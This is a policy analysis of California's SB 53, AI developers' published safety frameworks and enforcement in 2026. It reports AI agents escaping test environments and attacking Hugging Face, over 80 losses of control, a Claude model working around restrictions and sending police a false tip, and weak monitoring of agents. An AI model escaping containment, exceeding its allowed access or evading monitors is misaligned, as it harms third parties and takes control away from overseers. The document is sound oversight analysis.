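METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). This figure excludes salaries, but it is under 0.1% of the annual revenue of the smallest developer that SB 53 covers in full. Large developers can afford audits, but a nonprofit would find the same bill much harder to pay.

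OpenAI provided the credits free, and METR used a model from the same family as the one that had taken part in the attack. An auditor may therefore need the goodwill of the company it is examining, although this doesn't mean that METR's findings were wrong. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

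Newsom's panel suggested that state officials could assign evaluations to auditors, so that developers no longer choose who examines them. It also recommended that the state license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. Assigning auditors seems the more important change, because without it even licensed auditors would depend on developers for work, as California's wildfire evaluators depend on utilities.

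#### Secrecy

Auditors need to see information that developers have good reason to protect, such as training methods, security weaknesses and results that could help someone build a weapon. Each additional person with access makes a leak more likely, so publishing everything would be a mistake.

The need for secrecy is a stronger argument against publishing audits than against doing them, because officials can read a document that the public can't. SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from the state's public records law, and restricts the summaries to staff who need them. The same arrangement could cover an auditor's full report, with a shorter version for the public.

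#### Too few auditors

The shortage of auditors is harder to solve, and it was the reason for delaying the audits in the 2025 bill. The current jobs of people who worked on *Trust but Verify* suggest how small the field is. One of its writers now works for Anthropic, another for the Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers for OpenAI.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier developers. A government team might be able to examine all of them sooner, and more independently, than a new private industry could. Wildfire regulators, by comparison, have to check equipment across thousands of miles of countryside. But the small number of AI developers may understate the work, because a few developers can release many models, and each model may need difficult tests in several areas.

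The institute was commenting on a proposal for CAISI, a federal centre that tests AI models, to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation wasn't finished by a deadline. If CAISI were understaffed, it would miss deadlines and models would be released unchecked. Without a deadline, an understaffed CAISI could delay harmless models for months, so the requirement would need enough staff with or without a deadline.

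Some useful changes would need far fewer experts. Newsom's panel recommended extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, widening incident reporting, and cutting the normal deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The state could make these changes before it has any licensed auditors, and the reports would help it decide where to send the first auditors. California's legislators can introduce bills on these proposals from 7 December 2026.

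## Studies of the developers' published frameworks

SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both depend heavily on what developers choose to write in their frameworks. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. Most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025, revised 2026), Stelling, Murray and colleagues examined 12 companies' frameworks in detail. Six other companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework but had not done so. Alibaba and DeepSeek had never made the promise.

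### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, drew up 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, limits them and organises its decisions. Each area counts for a quarter of the total. One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored the fourth, then two more reviewed everything.

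Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.

The low scores are partly due to the criteria, which describe what older industries do after decades of practice. But some of the gaps would be easy to close, such as the one on how often a developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities.

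| Developer | When it promises to test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | After a fourfold rise in effective computing power, or six months of accumulated improvements | 100% |
| Naver | Every three months, or when performance rises sixfold | 90% |
| Microsoft | At least every six months | 75% |
| Amazon | "On an ongoing basis" and before major updates | 0% |

Anthropic got full marks for setting both a period of time and an amount of progress, measured in "effective" computing power, which also counts gains in efficiency. Amazon got 0% because it gave no specific frequency. This seems slightly harsh, since the researchers reserve 0% for subjects that a framework doesn't mention. The score has little effect on Amazon's total, because the criterion carries only 1.25% of the weight. If Amazon adopted Anthropic's schedule, its total would rise from 18% to about 19%.

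A score of 100% also doesn't mean that the tests are frequent enough. Anthropic's list of changes shows that it relaxed the testing interval from three months to six. The criterion also includes giving reasons for the chosen frequency, but the researchers don't mention any in their explanation of Anthropic's score. The score mainly shows that Anthropic had a clear schedule, which an outsider could use to check whether it ran its tests on time.

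### What nearly every framework lacked

Nine of the 12 companies scored 0% on looking for unknown risks before release, and none scored above 10%. Most frameworks covered two to four known risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and had no process for finding others.

No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Scores were even lower for safeguards against losing control of a model, with a median of 6%. The companies mostly described research they hoped to do. None promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

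Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the industry's best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where this company would score 75% against a median of 20%. Companies can borrow governance practices such as risk committees and internal auditors from banking or aviation, and at least one AI developer already has a version of most of them. In risk analysis, the same company would score only 39%, probably because nobody has yet worked out good methods for AI.

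Benchmarking could therefore improve governance a great deal, but it would do almost nothing about unknown risks, because no developer now has a good practice to copy. California's utilities had the same problem with grounding idle power lines. Here, though, a regulator could find a better example in an early version of OpenAI's framework. In it, OpenAI committed to a dedicated team effort to identify new categories of risk and admitted that its existing list was almost certainly incomplete. The company later dropped this commitment. Comparing each company with its own earlier promises can reveal practices that a comparison with its current peers would miss.

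### Good documents and good practice

These scores measure what companies wrote, so a company with strong safeguards will score badly if its framework is short, and one that ignores its own impressive framework will still score well. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't tell these cases apart without independent audits. They also scored whether a company described a process, not whether the process was good, so a developer could earn marks for a precise danger threshold that is far too high.

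The ranking depends on whether companies are assessed only on their frameworks. Meta ranked just above Google DeepMind in this assessment, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that led in AI capabilities. These smaller companies may have found it easy to promise strict controls on extremely dangerous models because they didn't expect to build one, or they may have had good ideas that the leaders should copy. The documents don't show which explanation is right.

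Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy from May 2025 instead of the Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic published for SB 53, because the voluntary policy was more comprehensive. Anthropic's score, the highest in the study, therefore does not measure the document that the company wrote to satisfy the law.

### Can anyone compare the thresholds?

A developer writing a framework needs some idea of how much harm is too much. In the 2025 versions of their frameworks, three developers described the harm they wanted to prevent in very different terms.

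| Developer | Harm |
|---|---|
| xAI | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure |
| OpenAI | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", with no definition |

Damage of $20 billion from a cyberattack on a power grid would be 20 times xAI's threshold but far below OpenAI's. Google DeepMind could classify such an attack either way.

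None of the three companies stated what probability of such harm it would accept, so xAI wasn't necessarily the most cautious. A 1% chance of killing 1,000 people means ten expected deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance means 0.001, so readers learn little about how much risk a company accepts unless it states the probability. xAI also scored 0% on measures to protect its models from theft, because it wrote only that it had "appropriate" security.

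Thresholds for what a model can do are closer to something a developer can test. OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research was a "generational" improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's earlier framework gave a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 rate of progress as an example. If an improvement that used to take 12 months now took four, that threefold acceleration would exceed Google DeepMind's example but not meet OpenAI's threshold, which would require the improvement in about ten weeks. However, the two companies use different baseline years, and "generational" is open to interpretation.

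The developers' frameworks also set out different responses. OpenAI promised to halt further development at its critical thresholds if its safeguards were inadequate. Amazon promised only that it would not deploy the model. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system.

Companies with identical thresholds could still make different decisions, because test results are often unclear. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A company that waited for proof of danger might have released the same models without those safeguards. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous model may pass.

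We can compare which commitments companies make in their frameworks, and often how firmly they word them. It is much harder to say which company's limits are strictest.

### How the promises changed

Google DeepMind announced version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025 under the title "Strengthening our frontier safety framework". Stelling and colleagues compared version 3.0 with version 2.0 and found that several changes weakened the framework.

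| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up AI research | Progress accelerates substantially, "e.g. 2x" | Progress accelerates substantially, with no figure |
| Cyberattacks | Two thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One threshold |
| Updating the safety argument | "Will be updated" | "May be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Who oversees decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
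| Competitors | No provision | Can justify deployment by the small risk it adds to that from competitors' models |

Google DeepMind's new framework was the only one of the 12 to address all four of the main dangers on the researchers' list, including harmful manipulation. But Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for its looser wording. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the company had learned that the old benchmarks were poor measures or wanted more freedom.

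xAI's changes raise a sharper question about timing. Its draft framework of February 2025 included specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and in August it published a final framework without them. xAI also changed a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" into a statement that it "may" do so. This doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, but the draft gave it no legal or contractual reason to keep them.

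#### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally if it could not make its models safe enough. According to Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic, unlike Google DeepMind, published extensive reasoning for the change.

They also report the argument that commitments in general should be flexible, because overly rigid ones can distort how a company assesses risk. This is plausible, since staff will be under pressure not to find a danger if finding one forces the company to stop training its best model. A bank may similarly avoid building a detailed risk model that its regulator could use against it. But a company that drops the requirement to stop to get a more honest assessment must still be willing to act on what it learns, and outsiders have less to hold it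 to.

Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objected to the lost promise and to the company's separate framework for SB 53, which he said was weaker and had no binding provisions on internal use of its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including supporting SB 53 and delaying its Mythos model, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. These decisions are evidence about Anthropic's character, but nobody can enforce them as commitments.

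The lost promise would barely change Anthropic's total score. Its policy on pausing scored 50%, and that criterion carries 3.25% of the total weight. If the score fell to zero and nothing else changed, the total would drop by 1.6 points. Anyone tracking frameworks over time should therefore read the revisions as well as the totals.

#### OpenAI adds safeguards and reopens its thresholds

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Its upcoming model Astra might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks, and another of its models had broken into Hugging Face. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said it was making the changes because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dated from 2023. OpenAI described them as part of a wider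 tightening, not just a response to the breach.

OpenAI's extra monitoring carries an overhead of about 20% in computing power, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it if the run uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. This would extend scrutiny to training, when a model can already cause harm if it escapes from its test environment. OpenAI called its proposals initial guidelines and was still working on a framework to codify them.

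A company has good reason to revisit a threshold as a model approaches it, because by then it knows much more about what the threshold means in practice. But this is also when raising the threshold would save it the most money. If OpenAI tightens its safeguards and also raises the threshold at which they apply, its framework could become stricter or looser overall, so outsiders need to compare both the safeguards and the thresholds in the old and new versions.

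### When competitors set the limit

Several companies have reserved the right to consider what their rivals have released. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without equivalent ones, because its own model would then add little risk. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI had a similar clause. Meta's threshold applied only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

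Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a major attack using AI. Developer A releases a powerful model without safeguards, which raises the chance to 3%. If Developer B does the same, the chance rises only to 3.1%, because attackers could already use A's model. B can truthfully say that it added very little risk. If A then restored its safeguards, that would also help very little, because attackers could switch to B's model. Each developer now accounts for a tiny marginal risk, although together they have more than tripled the chance of an attack.

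The case for these clauses is reasonable, since a safeguard achieves little if anyone can get the same help elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also points out that fixed thresholds can put careful companies at a disadvantage. But the clauses let the least careful developer set the limit for the others. A standard that applied to every developer would remove much of the reason for them.

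### The argument over a common yardstick

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure for such a standard. He wanted companies to agree on limits based partly on how well their language models predict the next piece of a text, the task they are first trained on in a stage called pretraining. Companies would not cross these limits until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better.

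The measure is perplexity, which OpenAI reports as a logarithm, also known as pretraining loss. Lower scores are better. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Assuming natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct next piece of code a probability of about 37%. A later model, which scored 0.76 (about 47%), began solving open mathematical problems. OpenAI expects further major capabilities at around 0.7.

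A week later, OpenAI added in *People must remain in control of the future* that a company should have to show that its safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold, and that the first threshold should focus on whether people can monitor the model. OpenAI said it had paused some of its work in September without knowing whether other companies were following comparable standards, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, which shared limits would reduce.

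Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing figures for Claude. He welcomed OpenAI's openness but argued that pretraining loss was a poor basis for limits, because later training can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that OpenAI's models illustrate this. The capability scores come from an index that Anthropic uses internally.

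| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi similarly notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, but still considers the loss a useful measure. Pachocki had acknowledged the same weakness and warned that companies' figures are hard to compare because they are based on different data.

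Kaplan also argued that developers could easily game the measure. To stay within a limit, a developer would want its model to look worse at prediction. If the test used computer code, for example, the developer could leave similar code out of pretraining and teach the model to program afterwards. An outside body could reduce this problem by testing every model on a varied set of secret texts, but the tests still wouldn't measure what the model learned after pretraining. Kaplan worried that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to pursue rewards in unintended ways.

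He proposed combining several other measures, including testing capability after all training is finished, testing whether a model can evade monitoring, and tracking how much AI speeds up research. He also suggested a delay before a company uses a new model internally to build its successor.

Both companies were proposing standards they would have to meet, and each favoured measures it already tracked. OpenAI had years of data on pretraining loss, while Anthropic had its capability index. Kaplan also reported that Anthropic's larger models had done better on automated tests for misaligned behaviour, which would weaken the case for limiting pretraining if the tests are reliable. He cautioned that the tests may be unreliable because the models are increasingly aware of being tested. Neither company is necessarily wrong, and OpenAI revealed commercially valuable information to make its case.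 But a regulator choosing between the measures would want to know how each would affect the companies' next models, which only the companies can easily predict.

Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in training, the threshold SB 53 uses to decide which developers it covers. A developer whose models all stayed below that threshold would not be covered, however capable the models were. Computing power is easier to measure than most dangers, but it too can become a poor guide as training methods improve.

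Pachocki's proposal did not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Kaplan's list included outside auditors based inside the companies. Such auditors would be useful whichever measure the industry chose, because without them each developer would calculate the figure that determines whether it has to stop.

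## Incidents, inspections and enforcement at AI developers

During SB 53's first year, outsiders could compare what AI developers had written with what the developers did in only a few cases, most of which are unresolved. Outsiders know about these cases mainly from the companies' own disclosures and published documents, so there may be many others. Four of the best documented cases follow.

| Case | What the company had said | Who raised it | Delay | Reach of SB 53 |
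|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Models with high hacking ability need extra safeguards | A watchdog group | About a week | Penalty if OpenAI broke its framework |
| OpenAI releases three models without risk tiers, June to September 2026 | Each model gets a tier in four areas of risk | The same group | About three months from the first release | Penalty if OpenAI broke its framework |
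| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July 2026 | Tests take place in secure, monitored environments | Hugging Face | Days | Apparently none |
| Anthropic's model sends police a false tip, July 2026 | Its framework covers loss of control | Anthropic | About two months | Probably no duty to report |

### An ambiguous condition

GPT-5.3-Codex is a model for writing software. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, it was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

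At that level, the framework calls for safeguards meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' promises, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model combined high hacking ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. It said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

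If high hacking ability alone triggers the safeguards, anyone can tell that they applied, because OpenAI had announced that it was treating the model as High. OpenAI reads the rule as also requiring long-range autonomy, and whether the model had that depends on the company's own tests. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its internal experts. The company wrote and interpreted the rule, and on its reading it also supplied most of the evidence on whether the rule applied.

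The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI clarified it only when releasing the newer model, and by then the company had a commercial interest in how it was read. SB 53 requires developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks, but a developer may be able to avoid that duty by saying it is only clarifying the text.

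The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account, Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released. Energy Safety, by contrast, can send back a vague passage in a wildfire plan before approving it.

Gallagher describes similar disputes at other companies. Google's framework promises new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 an updated version of Google's Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied because the update ran on that model, then added that it had done further evaluations. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made Gallagher suspect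 that the update had been running on a new model.

xAI's framework of August 2025 contained a precise limit. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, so xAI broke no state law on frameworks. But the case suggests that a number doesn't settle much if the company can decide afterwards which models it covers.

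The Midas Project looks for broken promises, so its cases don't show how often companies keep them. There is some insider evidence of the pressure on companies, though. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

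### Missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. In it, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each danger, it would place the model in one of three tiers with different safeguards.

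By mid-September OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself, and GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the safety reports for these models did not mention the tiers. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year.

OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and it had published assessments of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under it, rating Astra "critical" for hacking. But the Midas Project says the framework includes no assessment of loss of control, the danger that OpenAI had been warning about since July.

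This complaint is easier to check than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can search the safety reports for a tier. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI's staff assigned tiers without publishing them, but the attorney general could ask. The maximum penalty in a successful state lawsuit would be $3 million if the court counted each release as one violation, or $12 million if it counted each missing tier.

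Having two frameworks makes it harder to know what a company has promised. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* page says the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. A company could show the public its more ambitious document even though the state can probably enforce only the one written to comply with the law. In this case, OpenAI seems to have followed its older framework more closely than the one it wrote for regulators.

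### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI agents are programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office.

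OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. California's complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. It later admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

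OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, though SB 53 apparently did not require it to. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside the law's rules on disclosure and enforcement. The report is consistent with the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which covers losing control of a model only if someone is hurt or killed.

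More incidents came to light over the following months. OpenAI's models had obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, but the press reported this only in late September. Agents had also gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI.

In October the evaluator METR reported that outside researchers with deep access had found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents, and OpenAI then extended its monitoring. The inspection required OpenAI's permission, and nobody has published one like it for every major developer. The weakness may be common. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing,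 or on written instructions to restrain them.

### Anthropic's disclosures

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes. Anthropic said its Claude models had broken out of test environments and got into the systems of three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

In October, Anthropic disclosed more incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, including some sites run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

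In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported in October.

Hugging Face could discover the attack on its systems because it is a technology company and the intrusion was large. A police department that receives one more bad tip has no reason to suspect an AI developer, so discovery in such cases depends almost entirely on how well the developer keeps and searches its own records.

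A shorter reporting deadline would not solve this problem. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so a developer that takes two months to notice one can still report it on time. The false tip also probably did not count as a critical safety incident, since nobody was hurt.

### Eighty losses of control

OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR, the state said this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK cautions that these were cases OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

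The figure shows that the public record was incomplete, but it is of little use for comparing OpenAI with its rivals. Suppose Developer A has 100 incidents and finds 80% of them, while Developer B has 400 and finds 10%. A reports 80 incidents and B reports 40, so B looks twice as safe although it has had four times as many. OpenAI may also run more tests than other developers or use a broader definition of losing control. To compare companies, a regulator would need a common definition, the number of tests each one ran and someone to check the records.

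Companies that find and disclose incidents give others material to use against them. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, draws partly on the company's own disclosures. If the companies that look hardest for incidents face most of the legal trouble, developers will have a reason to look less.

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He had announced a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. A coalition of 15 states also demanded information from the company, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office reports in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

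The attorney general can demand documents before suing, so the state depends less on published frameworks than it would under SB 53 alone. But he seems to have received less than he wanted. The complaint alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

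#### The laws behind the case

The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance law in the Civil Code, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about its safety. Public nuisances are harms that affect a whole community or a large number of people.

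The introduction to the complaint doesn't mention SB 53 either, although it alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to the kind of failure SB 53 was written to punish. A breach of SB 53 could in principle support the state's case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers practices that break other laws. But the state didn't need to build its case around OpenAI's framework.

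This affects how much a self-written plan adds to enforcement. To prove that a developer broke its framework, the state must show what the framework required, which can be hard, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows. A claim about misleading statements can use any of the company's public statements, including blog posts, but it is weaker against a developer that promised very little.

The nuisance claim depends less on the developer's promises. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, an argument it could also make against a developer with a vague framework or none. But a court would have to judge how much care was enough, with no agreed standard for testing AI agents to guide it. A successful case could help create such a standard, but only after a long dispute about a single company.

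#### What the state wants

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, while SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be only $400,000, but other ways of counting could produce a much larger figure.

The other remedies could matter more. The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also wants a court order requiring the company to monitor its models and use secure test environments, as Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports. Such an order could be more specific than anything in SB 53.

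California has a financial reason to be lenient with AI companies. The Los Angeles Times reports that the AI industry attracted $366 billion in venture capital to the state in 2026, about half linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but a state may find it hard to sustain strict enforcement against companies that support its budget.

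#### OpenAI's answer

According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be singling it out for a problem that every large AI developer has found. It said it had worked constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. It also said that, since the attack, it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals.

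OpenAI is right that it was not alone, since Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. Those disclosures are a reason to examine the whole industry, but they don't refute the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own monitoring. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Four advocacy groups had filed a broader suit on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites, among other incidents, the false tip in Philadelphia and a case in which an Anthropic model got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so the groups relied on the Unfair Competition Law.

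### The European Commission and the research exemption

By mid-October 2026 the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

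The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers these incidents. OpenAI could say that it never meant its test to leave an isolated environment. The Commission could reply that the agents attacked a real company, regardless of what OpenAI intended.

The argument for an exemption is stronger for the unreleased model that took part in the Hugging Face attack than for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had released in preview in June. The argument is also harder to apply to Anthropic's incidents during ordinary internal use. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could investigate a model once it was on sale but might have no power over the tests where some of the most serious known incidents occurred.

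### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 on 21 August 2026, a month after announcing the attack. According to Constantin, it was the first major developer to do so. A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had argued in a letter that national bodies could carry out safety reviews "that a state simply cannot do".

OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. These changes would address the weakness the attack had exposed, because agents can do harm long before a company releases the model they run on. But developers would do the monitoring themselves, so the state would still need a way to check that they did it well.

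OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want these rules, because a law requiring safeguards like its own would make rivals pay for them too. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI as saying that its new safeguards had required substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could both bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would clearly qualify, but the false tip to the Philadelphia police would not, because Claude didn't have to break into anything or obtain confidential information to send it.

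## When AI frameworks reproduce the wildfire problems

In 2023 a researcher named Joseph wrote a case study of California's wildfire rules after Holden Karnofsky asked for evidence that could inform safety standards for AI developers. Joseph saw many parallels between the two fields, such as a few companies posing most of the catastrophic risk, risk that has grown quickly and is hard to estimate, and officials approving safety plans largely by judgement.

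Most of Joseph's conclusions were warnings. Even after the danger was clear, standards took five to ten years or more to have a real effect on all the utilities. Fires that look like warning signs in hindsight changed little, and regulators usually got much tougher with a utility only after it had caused a disaster. Profit explained the utilities' decisions better than reputation or concern for the public. But Joseph also found practices that AI regulators could copy, such as tying executives' pay to safety and paying outside experts who help the regulator.

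The case study took about 65 hours of research, interviews and writing. Joseph interviewed a Stanford researcher who advised Energy Safety, a former deputy director of that agency, a lawyer at a consumer group, and Joseph's own father, a former law firm president. Joseph disclosed these connections and warned that people who had worked with Energy Safety might be biased in its favour. None of the four spoke for a utility. Much of the written evidence came from the state audit and the *Frontline* investigation, so the case study does little to confirm either source independently.

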